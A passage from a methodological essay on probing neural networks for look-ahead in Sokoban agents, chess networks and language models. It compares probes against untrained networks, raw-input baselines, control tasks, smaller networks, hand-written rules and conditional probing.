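Only steps 5 and 6 distinguish the map rule from look-ahead. On those steps the map rule scores 50% and look-ahead scores 100%, a gap that a modest number of levels would be enough to confirm. Averaged over the whole walk, the gap shrinks to 14 percentage points. Macro F1 widens it somewhat, because up and down are rarer than right, but still mixes steps 5 and 6 with step 7, which can be predicted without look-ahead.

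Average accuracy is even less informative in a longer corridor. With N steps to the right, the copycat scores (N − 1)/(N + 1) and the map rule scores N/(N + 1), or about 90% and 95% for 20 steps. A probe that reads a genuine plan but makes a few random errors might also score 95%, so the average would not distinguish it from the map rule. Beating the copycat would not be strong evidence of look-ahead either, since the map rule does so without any.

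Wen and colleagues address the driving version of this problem by training a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. They then give more weight in training to the moments where that network fails, such as when the light turns green. A probe study could likewise score its probe only at the steps where a static predictor is wrong. The choice of static predictor would matter a good deal, because one that uses only past actions fails at an ordinary bend in a corridor, even though following the bend takes no look-ahead.

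### Patterns that span several moves

Even steps 5 and 6 may not be reliable evidence of look-ahead. A pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, p.b., argues that a network can learn to recognise patterns several moves long and could then give the right answer without calculating the moves. p.b. first made this argument in comments on the post introducing the work of Jenner and colleagues, and followed it in September 2024 with an experiment on composed chess problems.

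In p.b.'s account of the same knight sacrifice, the network starts by learning that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. At first it suggests the sacrifice in some positions where it fails. With more training it learns the exceptions: the move is bad if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. The network ends up with a very detailed description of the positions in which the sacrifice works, without ever playing the moves through and assessing where they lead.

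This account predicts much of what Jenner and colleagues found. A network that recognises the pattern has to check whether the rook can use h4, so h4 will hold important information, and overwriting it will disrupt the network's choice of the knight move. The probe will find the rook's landing square because the pattern includes it. p.b. thinks that the network contains this information under both explanations, which differ over "how it got there", and that methods of this kind therefore cannot separate them even in principle.

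Look-ahead and pattern recognition would generalise differently. Look-ahead, in p.b.'s sense, combines two general skills, predicting plausible moves and judging positions, so it works on combinations that were absent from training. Pattern recognition becomes more and more specialised. If the training games never included a bishop dropping back to block a rook's check in this kind of position, the pattern network would still play the sacrifice, even if it had a circuit that correctly worked out where bishops can go. Long combinations are the extreme case, because there are so many that almost every one is new.

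p.b. also appeals to human players. A strong player can recognise the knight sacrifice at a glance and play it instantly in a fast game, checking that the conditions hold without calculating. Calculation feels different, since it takes effort and proceeds one move after another.

Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on one spectrum, and imagined the steps between them. A network might learn the trick for one set of squares, then for its mirror image, then for any piece capturing on g6 because the pawn that guards it cannot safely recapture, and move by small steps towards a general method. p.b. answered that the argument works without a sharp boundary, as long as some region of the spectrum is plainly pattern recognition and would still produce the published results. That seems logically right, but it leaves open how much of Leela's play falls in that region.

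p.b. proposed a thought experiment to make the disagreement concrete. One network is trained both to choose the best move and to state whether the position contains a forced checkmate. One type of combination is removed from the checkmate examples but kept in the move examples. A network that relies on patterns will still play the combination but should fail to announce the checkmate, because it has never seen that pattern linked to one. A network that looks ahead can follow its own predicted moves to the end and find the mate. Jenner expected a network to pass this test if the missing combination was a narrow one, but was much less sure about a broad category such as all back-rank mates. He thought success was plausible even then if the two tasks shared most of the network, so a pass might not persuade p.b. that the network had looked ahead.

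The corridor agent could have learned its choice in the same way. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million moves, enough for millions of games, and many of those levels will have had a target in a narrow passage with something the agent needed beyond it. An agent penalized often enough for filling such passages could learn to avoid them on sight. It would turn into the correct room every time, its activations would mark the bad room as one to avoid, and a probe would score 7 out of 7, even if the agent had never worked out where the box would end up. Distinguishing this from look-ahead would require levels where the push causes trouble in a way the agent has not met in training.

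## Is the probe doing the work? Untrained networks, raw inputs and control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its score may come from its own training rather than from the network it reads. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, on the raw input, or on meaningless labels. Each comparison rules out a specific alternative explanation for the score, but a probe can pass all of them even if the network holds only static features of the current position.

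### Untrained networks

For an untrained-network baseline, researchers copy the network's architecture, set the weights at random, run the same inputs through the copy and train a fresh probe on its activations. Different inputs usually produce different activations in the copy, so by the data-processing argument it loses none of the input's information about the future. The copy also has the same connections as the original. Each layer of the DRC agent combines a square with its immediate neighbours, and nine layers run before every move, so information can cross the whole 8×8 board within one move even with random weights. The copy lacks only the useful arrangement of this information that training would have produced.

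Probes can do surprisingly well on an untrained network. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) randomly reset the weights of the small version of GPT-2, a language model, and trained probes to label words with their part of speech. Always choosing the most common tag would be right 12.6% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer reached 94.0% on the trained network and 47.9% on the random one. When they instead gave each distinct word an arbitrary tag, the same probe still reached 45.7% on the random network. Because the probe did almost as well with arbitrary tags as with real ones, it was probably memorizing a tag for each word, which only requires the random network to preserve the word's identity.

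Comparing a probe's score on a trained network with its score on a randomly initialised copy controls for what the probe can do without training, and the remaining difference is due to training. The chess probe predicts Leela's third move with 92% accuracy, but only 15% on a random copy, so training made the answer much easier to read. However, a network that chose its moves purely by recognising patterns would also learn features that help predict the later move, and its random copy would have none of them in a readable form. A probe on this network would also beat the baseline by a wide margin, so the size of the margin can't distinguish it from a network that calculates.

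The margin also depends on the probe. On the random GPT-2, a linear probe reached 38.8%, nine points less than the probe with a hidden layer. Barez and colleagues describe the extreme case, a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match a chosen causal model to any network, even a randomly initialised one. Barez and colleagues advise preferring simple probes and comparing them with probes on random representations.

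Bush and colleagues do not appear to have probed an untrained Sokoban agent. Their main comparison is with the raw board, and their appendix has no heading for a test on random weights. They did probe snapshots of the agent saved every million moves over the first 50 million moves of training, but even the earliest had already trained for a million moves.

Using an untrained Sokoban agent as a baseline takes care, because the labels record what the agent itself goes on to do. If the untrained agent played its own games, it would wander, and a probe might fail only because the wandering is hard to predict. It would be better to run the trained agent's games through the untrained network and keep the trained agent's labels. The two probes would then predict the same labels and differ only in the activations they receive. The chess puzzles avoid this problem because their labels come from the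 best line of play.

### Raw inputs

A raw-input baseline trains the probe on the observation instead of the network's activations. The Sokoban agent's observation has seven numbers for each square, which record what is on it, such as a wall, a box or a target. Bush and colleagues trained probes on these numbers and, separately, on each layer's 32 activations for the square, for both of their labels, the agent's steps and the box pushes.

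The one-square probes on activations have 160 weights, and the 3×3 probes on activations have 1,440. Bush and colleagues trained each probe from five random starting points on the 3,000 recorded games and tested it on the other 1,000.

These are the one-square probes' F1 scores for the agent's steps, averaged over classes. The first row shows what a rule that always answers NEVER would score if 80% of squares had that label.

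| Predictor | Numbers it receives | Weights | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always NEVER | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Probe on raw input | 7 | 35 | about 0.23 |
| Probe on layer 3 activations | 32 | 160 | about 0.85 |

The raw-input probe has a macro F1 of only 0.23, although its F1 on the class NEVER is about 0.90. Always answering NEVER would score about 0.89 on that class. A macro F1 of 0.23 means that the five class scores add up to about 1.15, which leaves 0.25 for the four directions, or about 0.06 each. The raw-input probe has therefore learned almost nothing about which way the agent will go.

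A score of 0.23 is roughly what one should expect from a predictor that receives only the contents of a single square, since it can do little more than assign one answer to each kind of content. For an empty floor square, the safest answer is NEVER, because the agent might enter from any of four sides or not at all. The gap between 0.23 and 0.85 therefore rules out the explanation that the label follows from what is on the square, which was never likely.

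The comparison also gives the activation probe more information than the raw-input probe. Nine layers can bring information from the rest of the board into a square's activations, and the agent's memory adds earlier moves. An untrained agent would have been a useful third comparison, since its layers also mix information across squares and its memory also carries over from move to move.

The 3×3 probes partly correct the imbalance. Adding the eight surrounding squares improves the raw-input probe significantly but barely improves the activation probe, even though it gives that probe nine times as many activations. Bush and colleagues seem right to conclude from this that the agent keeps its information about a square at that square and does not spread it over the neighbours.

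The improvement in the raw-input probe also shows that some of the agent's future can be predicted from a square's immediate surroundings, such as which sides are walled off, whether the agent is next to the square, or whether there is a target beside a box. But a 3×3 patch covers only nine of the 64 squares, and the probe is linear, so it adds up separate contributions from the squares and cannot, for instance, follow a corridor round a corner. The baseline therefore rules out simple readings of the local layout, but not a static rule that uses the whole map.

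The results for box pushes follow the same pattern, with the activation probes far ahead of the raw-input probes. Scores differ little between layers, though layer 2 generally does slightly better than layer 1. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent refines its plans from layer to layer. Similar scores in every layer are compatible with that, but would also be expected if all three layers carried static layout features. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded routes on the board, the box routes contained far fewer mistakes than the walking routes. They think the agent plans mainly where to push the boxes and fills in its own walking afterwards. Box routes could also be easier to predict, since a box has fewer ways to move than the agent does.

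A strong raw-input baseline leaves little room for the activation probe to do better. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) therefore uses test cases on which the baseline fails. Jiang trained small networks on strings of two kinds of bracket, such as ( [ ]. One group learned to name the innermost bracket still open, and another learned to report how many brackets were open. Jiang then probed both groups for the innermost open bracket, testing only at closing brackets after which that bracket was one opened at least eight symbols earlier.

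A predictor that used only the current symbol, or only the position in the string, scored about 50%, which is chance. One that used the number of times each symbol had occurred so far scored 75.5%, without any information about their order. Jiang therefore built a second test set that matched cases on these counts and on the last four symbols. On this set, the counting predictor scores exactly 50%.

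Any score above 50% must now come from something other than the counts and the last few symbols. The probe scored 96.1% at the third of four layers in transformers trained to name the bracket, and 54.3% in those trained to report the exact depth. In Mamba, a different architecture, the scores were 80.4% and 50.3%. The networks trained on depth are a stricter comparison than an untrained copy, because they had the same architecture and inputs and were also trained. The difference shows that training to name the bracket made it readable to the probe, whereas beating an untrained copy would only have shown that some kind of training did.

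In the earlier example of a corridor leading to two rooms, the same approach would test only at steps 5 and 6, on levels matched in pairs so that the map looks equally good for going up and for going down. The matching controls only for the static features the researcher thought to match. This was fairly easy in Jiang's task because the rules of a bracket string are known and there are few obvious shortcuts, but a Sokoban level has many more.

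### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible answers but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary receives one of 45 tags at random, with common tags drawn more often, and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always be a preposition. Grammar is of no help here, so the probe has to memorise the tag of each word. Its best possible score is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus whatever it gains by guessing the rest. Hewitt and Liang then define

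selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units left the real score almost unchanged at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network in training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

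Hewitt and Liang also tested a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of positions as the chess probe does. It scored 89.0% at finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, and 82.4% on a control task in which each word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Grammar and chess are too different for these scores to apply to the chess probe, but the results are a reason not to assume that a probe of this form is too simple to memorise.

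This invented example shows one of several possible designs for a control task for future moves. Each distinct 3×3 patch of board around a square gets a label drawn at random from UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER, in the proportions of the real labels. The patch keeps that label in every level and at every moment of the game. The 160-weight probe is then trained to predict these labels from the agent's activations. Some patches around a box might be labelled as follows.

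| Patch around the box | Usual real label for the push | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| Target to the right, floor to the left | RIGHT | UP |
| Target above, floor below | UP | NEVER |
| Walls above and to the left | NEVER | DOWN |

The control task gives random labels to patches because patches recur from level to level, as words recur from sentence to sentence, so a probe can memorise their labels in training and use them on new levels. Whole boards rarely recur, so if each board had its own random label, every probe would fail the control task on new levels and look selective. Selectivity measured as a difference in accuracy is also limited because most labels are NEVER. If NEVER covers 80% of squares, a probe that always gives that answer is about 80% accurate on the control task, so even a probe that is perfect on the real task can't have a selectivity much above 20 points. Taking the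 difference in macro F1 avoids this.

Suppose the agent cannot look ahead and simply pushes any box onto a neighbouring target. It will produce real labels like those in the table. Its activations need only represent which side of the box the target is on, and a linear probe can read that with a few weights. To do well on the control task, the probe would have to tell many patches apart and attach an unrelated answer to each. The probe will therefore score high on the real task and low on the control task, so its selectivity will be high even though the agent has computed nothing beyond its next push.

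High selectivity means that the link between the activations and the label is much simpler than an arbitrary one, which is true of both a stored plan and a good static rule. A plan stored in a complicated form might even give lower selectivity, since reading it would take a more flexible probe. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That is usually what a researcher wants to know about a property of the present input, such as a word's part of speech. It isn't enough for a future move, because a network can encode very good evidence about where a box will go without having worked out where it will go.

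### What a control score measures

Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that only the probe can learn arbitrary labels, since a network trained on ordinary text can't contain random tags. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by running the control task on both the trained and the random GPT-2. If only the probe learned the tags, its control score should have been about the same on both. They used a linear probe, a probe with a hidden layer, and their own method, prompting. Prompting learns a series of vectors to place in front of the text, and GPT-2 itself outputs the tag, so there is no separate classifier.

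| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |

The control scores fall by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the probe with a hidden layer and 67 for prompting, so how well a method learns arbitrary labels depends on the network as well as the method. Which method looks best also depends on the control used. Prompting is the least selective of the three, but on the random network it scores barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. Li and colleagues trust the random network more and see the conflicting results as a problem for control tasks.

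One plausible explanation is that a trained network keeps each word's identity in a clearer form, which makes it easier to attach any label to the word, sensible or not. Hewitt and Liang had seen something similar when they compared layers. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that word identity may be easier to access in the first layer.

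In a Sokoban agent, selectivity could fall from one layer to the next because the deeper layer represents the local patch more clearly, even if both layers hold the same information about the future. Selectivity is safest for choosing between probes on one layer of one network. It is unreliable for judging which layer contains a plan, or whether a trained agent has more of a plan than an untrained one.

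### Labels that depend on timing

Game recordings also have a regularity that a control based on board patches would miss. Near the end of a Sokoban game, almost every square is labelled NEVER, so a probe can predict labels better from any sign of how far the game has progressed, such as the number of boxes already on targets. Two recent studies of language and sequence models have built controls for this kind of regularity.

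Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from one point in a language model's written step-by-step solution and copied them into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. This sometimes led the model to the right answer, and they trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether it would.

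Copies from early in the solution work more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas made two sets of control labels to measure this. One gives each position a random label that is the same across all solutions. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but assigns the successes to random questions.

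They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, the control with one label per position scored 0.615, and the control with shuffled labels scored 0.552. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. Success rates by position can therefore explain only part of the probes' performance. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, but one, on a task about causal judgements, did so by only 0.042 and was hardly better than guessing.

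The shuffled control rules out position as an explanation, but little else. If some questions are easy, copies may work at every point in their solutions, and a probe that recognised easy questions would beat the control without detecting anything specific to the current point in the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe only on questions it had not been trained on, which stops it from memorising individual questions but not from learning what easy ones have in common. Easy levels would cause the same problem in Sokoban.

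In the bracket task, each string has a sequence of labels, such as depths of 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. Jiang creates control labels by giving the entire sequence to a different string. This preserves how often each label appears at each position and how labels follow one another, but breaks their connection to the string. Jiang used ten such shuffles across three trainings of the networks. For depth, the control probes averaged between 24.2% and 24.3% accuracy, compared with 24.2% for a predictor that knows only the position and 100% for the real probes.

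Keeping the label sequences whole when shuffling would matter in a game, because a square's label usually stays the same for many moves. If a researcher shuffled the label for each move separately, the control labels would keep changing from one move to the next while the board hardly changed. No probe could fit them well, so the real probe would look better than it should.

A Sokoban control task could give each game the complete label record of another game, which would preserve how often each label occurs at each square and move. But a probe trained on the real labels would beat this control even if it had found only the positions of the walls. Levels have different walls, so the borrowed labels would often have the agent walking through them, whereas the real labels never do.

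A tighter control would swap labels only between squares for which a static predictor gives the same output. Given only that output, the swapped labels would be as plausible as the real ones, so a probe that did better on the real labels would have to be using something the predictor lacks. But if the predictor uses only the walls, a probe can beat the control by reading the positions of the boxes. Beating the control would be much better evidence that the agent has computed something about its future if the predictor were a network trained on the whole board and the history of the game.

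## Would a predictor without planning do as well? Non-planning agents, shallow networks and simple rules

The closest published equivalent to a predictor without planning is a baseline network that Chung and colleagues trained for Sokoban. It receives the whole board and the agent's current move, but no earlier moves, and predicts the agent's next five moves. Chung and colleagues then added information from inside the agent to the network's input and measured how much its predictions improved. They did this for agents that plan by design and for one that they class as non-planning.

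### Four agents and one predictor

Chung and colleagues use "planning" to mean consulting a simulator or a learned model of the game before acting. Two of their agents are built to do this. MuZero learns a model of the game and runs a tree search in it before every move, while Thinker learns both a model and how to use it. The third, a DRC agent, has no such model but behaves in some ways as if it planned. The fourth, IMPALA, named after its training algorithm, is a convolutional network without memory. They class it as non-planning because agents of this type have no model or planning procedure and usually do badly at games that require planning, not because of anything found inside the network.

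Each agent trained for 25 million moves, a tenth of what Bush and colleagues used. Chung and colleagues then recorded 50,000 moves for training the predictor and 10,000 for testing it. A prediction counts as correct only if all five moves are right. If errors were independent, a predictor that got each move right 83% of the time would score about 39% (0.83⁵ ≈ 0.39).

For MuZero, the board and the current move gave a score of 40%. Adding the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most often raised the score to 87%. Some errors remain because MuZero runs a new search at every move and may switch to another line. For Thinker, adding its plans gave a similar gain.

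The 40% is as important as the 87%, because it is how often a network with no access to MuZero's plans predicted the next five moves exactly. MuZero certainly plans, but a probe that scored 40% on some other agent would be no evidence of planning. The baseline may look ahead a little itself, since it is a fairly large network and could learn to work out a few moves, although 50,000 examples is not much to learn that from.

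### The same kind of gain from a non-planning agent

The extra information was the activations in the DRC agent's memory at every tick and, for IMPALA, the activations of the last convolutional layer. Both gave a moderate improvement. Chung and colleagues had expected the DRC agent's activations to be more informative than IMPALA's, but they describe the two gains in the same terms.

A predictor may do better with the agent's activations than with the board alone because the activations store plans, or because they describe the present board in a form that is easier to learn from. Suppose a box is stuck against a wall and can no longer reach any target. A predictor given only the board must learn from its examples what a stuck box looks like. An agent trained on millions of moves probably already has a feature for stuck boxes, so a predictor given its activations needs to learn only that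 the agent leaves such boxes alone. That predictor would do better even if the agent did no planning.

A gain over the board-only baseline fits both explanations, planning and better features, because both imply that activations are a better starting point than the raw board, and neither implies how much better. IMPALA's gain supports the second explanation. If IMPALA does not plan, its gain must come from better features, and the DRC agent's gain may have the same source. The DRC agent could still have plans, since similar gains can have different causes.

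A second task gave a different result. Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue, which has no effect on the game, and had the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Activations did not improve these predictions for either DRC or IMPALA. Chung and colleagues think the agents probably drop the blue square from their representations because it never affects reward. Adding IMPALA's earlier layers, which still represent the blue square, helped slightly, which supports this explanation.

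That explanation seems incomplete, because the predictor also receives the board, which shows the blue square. If the activations contained the agent's route in a usable form, the predictor could compare the route with the square's position. The lack of a gain is therefore weak evidence against a stored route, at least in agents with this much training. The evidence is weak because the predictor compresses each input into a short vector before combining them, which may lose the details of a route.

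### Predicting an agent by running it

Chung and colleagues also tried to predict the DRC and IMPALA agents without using their activations. They trained a separate model of the game alongside each agent, ran the agent's policy inside it for five steps, and gave the predictor the result. With an accurate model, this worked better than anything else they tried, and made both agents more predictable than MuZero and Thinker were from their own plans.

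This applies the argument about deterministic agents, and it works whether or not the policy plans. Anyone who can run IMPALA can predict its next five moves with high accuracy, so predictability is very weak evidence of how an agent chooses.

Simulation depends on the quality of the model. Chung and colleagues degraded the model in three ways, by shrinking it, by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves, and by showing the agent up to one square from its true position. The small model sometimes showed the agent pushing a box through a wall. In these settings, predictions of the agent's moves generally lost more accuracy when they came from simulation than when they came from the plans of MuZero and Thinker, probably because a policy behaves erratically in states not seen in training. For the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

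### Smaller and shallower networks

Another control is to probe a network that can do less computation before each move. If a probe predicts the future equally well from such a network, the label probably takes little computation to predict.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a reduced DRC agent, DRC(1,1), with one layer that runs once per move instead of three layers that run three times. It has 0.99 million weights, against 1.29 million for the full agent. A probe for the directions of future box moves reached an F1 of 72.3% on the small agent and 86.4% on the full agent, but the two scores come from levels of different difficulty, so the gap is only a rough guide. The full agent's probe correctly predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen, while the small agent's probe is good at the next few box moves but worse at distant ones.

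Distant box moves are therefore easier to decode from some trained Sokoban networks than from others. This would be expected if predicting them requires calculation, but a smaller network will also have poorer static features, which could also explain the difference. DRC(1,1) is not a clean non-planning control either, because its memory lets it continue computing from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues regard it as a short-range planner.

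Their other comparison is harder to interpret. They trained a ResNet, a convolutional network that computes each move from the current board alone. It has 3.07 million weights and solves about 60% of the medium-difficulty levels they probed it on. A probe on its activations reached an F1 of 84.5%, close to the full DRC agent's score. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the ResNet also represents plans, although it is worse at finding correct ones.

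Yet Taufeeque and colleagues' network is much the same type as the IMPALA agent that Chung and colleagues class as non-planning. It was trained about 80 times longer, for two billion moves, so it may have learned to plan where the IMPALA agent did not. If so, researchers cannot pick a non-planning control by its architecture. If it did not learn to plan, a probe can score around 85% on a network that does not plan. The probe scores alone are consistent with either conclusion.

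Comparing layers within one network avoids the differences between agents. An early layer can combine little information from across the board, so a probe on it shows how much of the future is readable after a small amount of processing. In the ResNet, the probe's F1 rises from the early to the middle layers, which Taufeeque and colleagues interpret as the network improving its plan layer by layer. The rise shows that the labels depend on more than each square's immediate surroundings, since otherwise the first layers would do as well as any. But the probe could still be reading static features that take several layers to build, such as whether a corridor leads to a target.

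The same comparison is less useful in a DRC agent, because its first layer is not shallow. The last layer's output feeds back into the first at each tick, so after the third tick the first layer's activations result from seven successive layers of computation, plus whatever the memory held from earlier moves. Bush and colleagues' first-layer scores therefore cannot serve as a shallow baseline. A probe on the first layer after the first tick of a game would come closer to one.

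### A probe that failed

Bush and colleagues' main labels describe what will happen at particular squares on the board. An agent could instead store its plan as a sequence of actions, such as left, left, up, right. To test for this, they also trained probes to predict which action the agent would take in exactly n steps, for every n from 1 to 10. These probes did not work, which helps to establish what the successful ones found.

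The answer depends on the whole board, so each probe received all the activations of a layer and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the one-square probes. These probes did better than probes of the same kind trained on the raw observation of the whole board, but not by a large margin.

The two kinds of label describe nearly the same future, so the activations that support one must contain much of the information needed for the other. But a linear probe may not be able to convert one into the other. Suppose the activations mark a route across the board with an arrow on each square. To find the agent's third action, one has to follow the arrows from the agent's square to the third square on the route and read the arrow there. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, and a linear probe cannot chain lookups because it only computes a fixed weighted sum of activations. Bush and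 colleagues add that the agent may have several planned routes on the board, and that it is usually unclear which one it will take first.

The failure is therefore good evidence that the agent does not store a list of upcoming actions in a linearly readable form, though a more flexible probe might recover one. It also shows that a larger probe does not necessarily predict future moves well. Finally, it suggests one reason why Chung and colleagues found a moderate gain for their DRC agent. They probed for a sequence of actions in time, while the agent may store its future moves by location.

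Probes were moderately better at predicting the direction from which the agent will enter a square than the direction in which it will leave. They scored only mildly higher when predicting just whether the agent will visit the square, so the activations do encode the directions. None of these results favours planning over static prediction, because a network that marked each box with the direction of the nearest target would also organise its activations by square, and a probe for the action in n steps would do badly on it too.

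### Rules written by hand

Trained baselines can be hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what they have learned. A hand-written rule is weaker but transparent, and if it predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the rule is enough to explain the probe's score.

Three simple rules could serve as baselines in Sokoban. The simplest repeats the agent's last action, which predicts the next few steps well in corridors but gives no label for squares elsewhere on the board. The second draws the shortest route from each box to the nearest target, labels the squares along it with the direction of travel, and labels the rest NEVER. Bush and colleagues' box probe predicts the same kind of label, so macro F1 can be used to compare the two. The third tries each possible move, scores the resulting board, for example by summing the distances from the boxes to their nearest targets, and chooses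 the best. Neither Bush and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues appear to have scored rules like these against their probes. The nearest substitute is the probe on raw input, whose macro F1 for the agent's steps rises from 0.23 to 0.46 when it receives a 3×3 patch instead of one square, still far below the 0.90 of the matching probe on the third layer's activations.

Rules can contain a search of their own. Finding a shortest route, for example, means exploring paths through the level. An agent that matched the second rule exactly might be looking ahead along each box's path while ignoring how one push affects the others.

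*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) compares image-generating networks, trained to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard, with a rule that plays a checkmate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, and otherwise a check. The rule finds the first move in 38.0% of the 10,000 test puzzles, against 63.9% for one version of the network. Stockfish, a strong chess engine, finds the answer at its shallowest search depth in 7,748 of the puzzles, and the rule solves only 42.3% of those. But Stockfish at that depth would be a poor stand-in for a player that does not look ahead. Even its shallowest search plays out any pending captures before judging a position, and the network that does the judging learned from longer searches.

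Razlighi and colleagues also ran one of the most careful comparisons between a probe and static predictors. They trained linear probes on the network to find the squares of the opponent's reply and of the solver's follow-up move. They excluded squares used by earlier moves in the line, so that the probe could not succeed by detecting squares the network was about to mark. For the static predictors, they gave the same kind of probe either a description of the pieces around each square, or that description plus the correct first move. The scores below are average precision, which measures how high a probe ranks the right squares, on a scale from 0 to 100.

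| Probe's input | Opponent's reply | Follow-up move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Board | 32.1 | 38.0 |
| Board and correct first move | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Network before chess training | 39.2 | 39.0 |
| Network after chess training | 47.8 | 47.1 |

The trained network does better by about seven points for the reply and six for the follow-up, and these margins are statistically solid. But a linear probe given the board and the first move achieves roughly 85% of the trained network's improvement over chance. Someone who compared the network only with chance would have credited it with the whole improvement. A more flexible predictor given the same board and move might close some of the remaining gap. Jenner and colleagues' chess probe also receives the first move, so a board-and-move baseline would be a useful addition to their comparison with an untrained network.

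Some studies compare their decoders with much weaker rules. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and avoid predators in a large walled arena. A linear decoder predicted an agent's position relative to its starting point 50 to 100 steps ahead with better than chance accuracy, which they read as support for long-range planning. Their chance level, based on the agent's average displacement per step, is easy to beat because an agent that moves one square at a time and keeps returning to known places will often be near its present position or on its way back. The network was also trained to report its current position, and without that objective the decoding fell to chance. This suggests that the decoder relied on the network's record of its current position. A rule that predicted the future position from the current one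 would have tested for this.

In language, the simplest rule is to guess common words. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict upcoming tokens, the units of text a language model produces, and compared them with a baseline that used only token frequencies. In ordinary text, the probes no longer beat this baseline when predicting eight tokens ahead.

A rule can also beat the probe. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gave a language model small symbolic mazes with two starting actions. The probe had to name the second state along the path that the model did not choose, using activations recorded just before the model answered. It scored only when it was right in both of two related mazes, which blind guessing would achieve about 2.8% of the time. The probe scored 2.0%, while a baseline that used seven features of the text plus the model's choice, and traced no paths, scored 19.5%.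 Later checks found that the probe could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about the model. The baseline's score still shows that a respectable result on this task would not have required access to the model's thinking.

Sion also tested the original target, the final state of the unchosen path, against a simple rule before recording any activations. In all 300 trial mazes, the target was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. Sion dropped it because a reader could find it without following a path. Checking labels against simple rules takes little effort at that stage and would work equally well on Sokoban levels.

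### Counting only what the rule misses

Subtracting a rule's score from a probe's score can mislead because the two may be right about different cases. A network might represent only the awkward pushes and handle the obvious ones in some other way. A probe on its activations would then score below a rule that gets every obvious push right, even though the activations contain the information about awkward pushes that the rule lacks.

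Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by giving the baseline to the probe. Let B be the rule's output and h the activations. They train one probe on both, joined into a single list of numbers, and another on B joined to a list of zeros, which keeps the two probes the same size. The measure is

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is performance on test data. The usual comparison is Perf(h) − Perf(B), which penalises the activations for everything they leave out. In the new version, the activations need only supply what is missing from B.

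If Perf is the average log probability that a probe assigns to the correct label, the gain estimates a version of usable information:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Here Y is the label, V is the family of allowed probes, such as all linear ones, and H_V is the lowest average uncertainty about Y that any probe in V can reach. The gain is relative to V, so it can change if a different family is used.

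Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo, the language model from the control-task experiments, with each word's context-free vector as B. By simple subtraction, its two upper layers carried 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline from the lower of these layers to the higher was a loss of information already available from the word itself. Something similar could happen in Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues' one-square probes predict box pushes less well from the third layer than from the second. The third layer may hold less information about upcoming pushes, or it may only have lost some information about the layout. Conditioning on a layout rule would help to show which.

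In an example with invented numbers, a simple rule predicts which way the agent will push a box from each of 1,000 squares. Under the rule, each box takes the shortest route to its nearest target. The rule always predicts one of the four directions and is right on 800 squares.

| Probe's input | Correct where the rule is right (800) | Correct where the rule is wrong (200) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
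| Rule's output and zeros | 800 | 0 | 800 (80%) |
| Activations alone | 660 | 120 | 780 (78%) |
| Rule's output and activations | 780 | 120 | 900 (90%) |

The conditional gain is 90 − 80 = +10 points, whereas simple subtraction gives 78 − 80 = −2 points and makes the activations look worse than useless. The combined probe is right on 120 (60%) of the 200 squares where the agent does not do what the rule predicts, but wrong on 20 squares where the rule is right.

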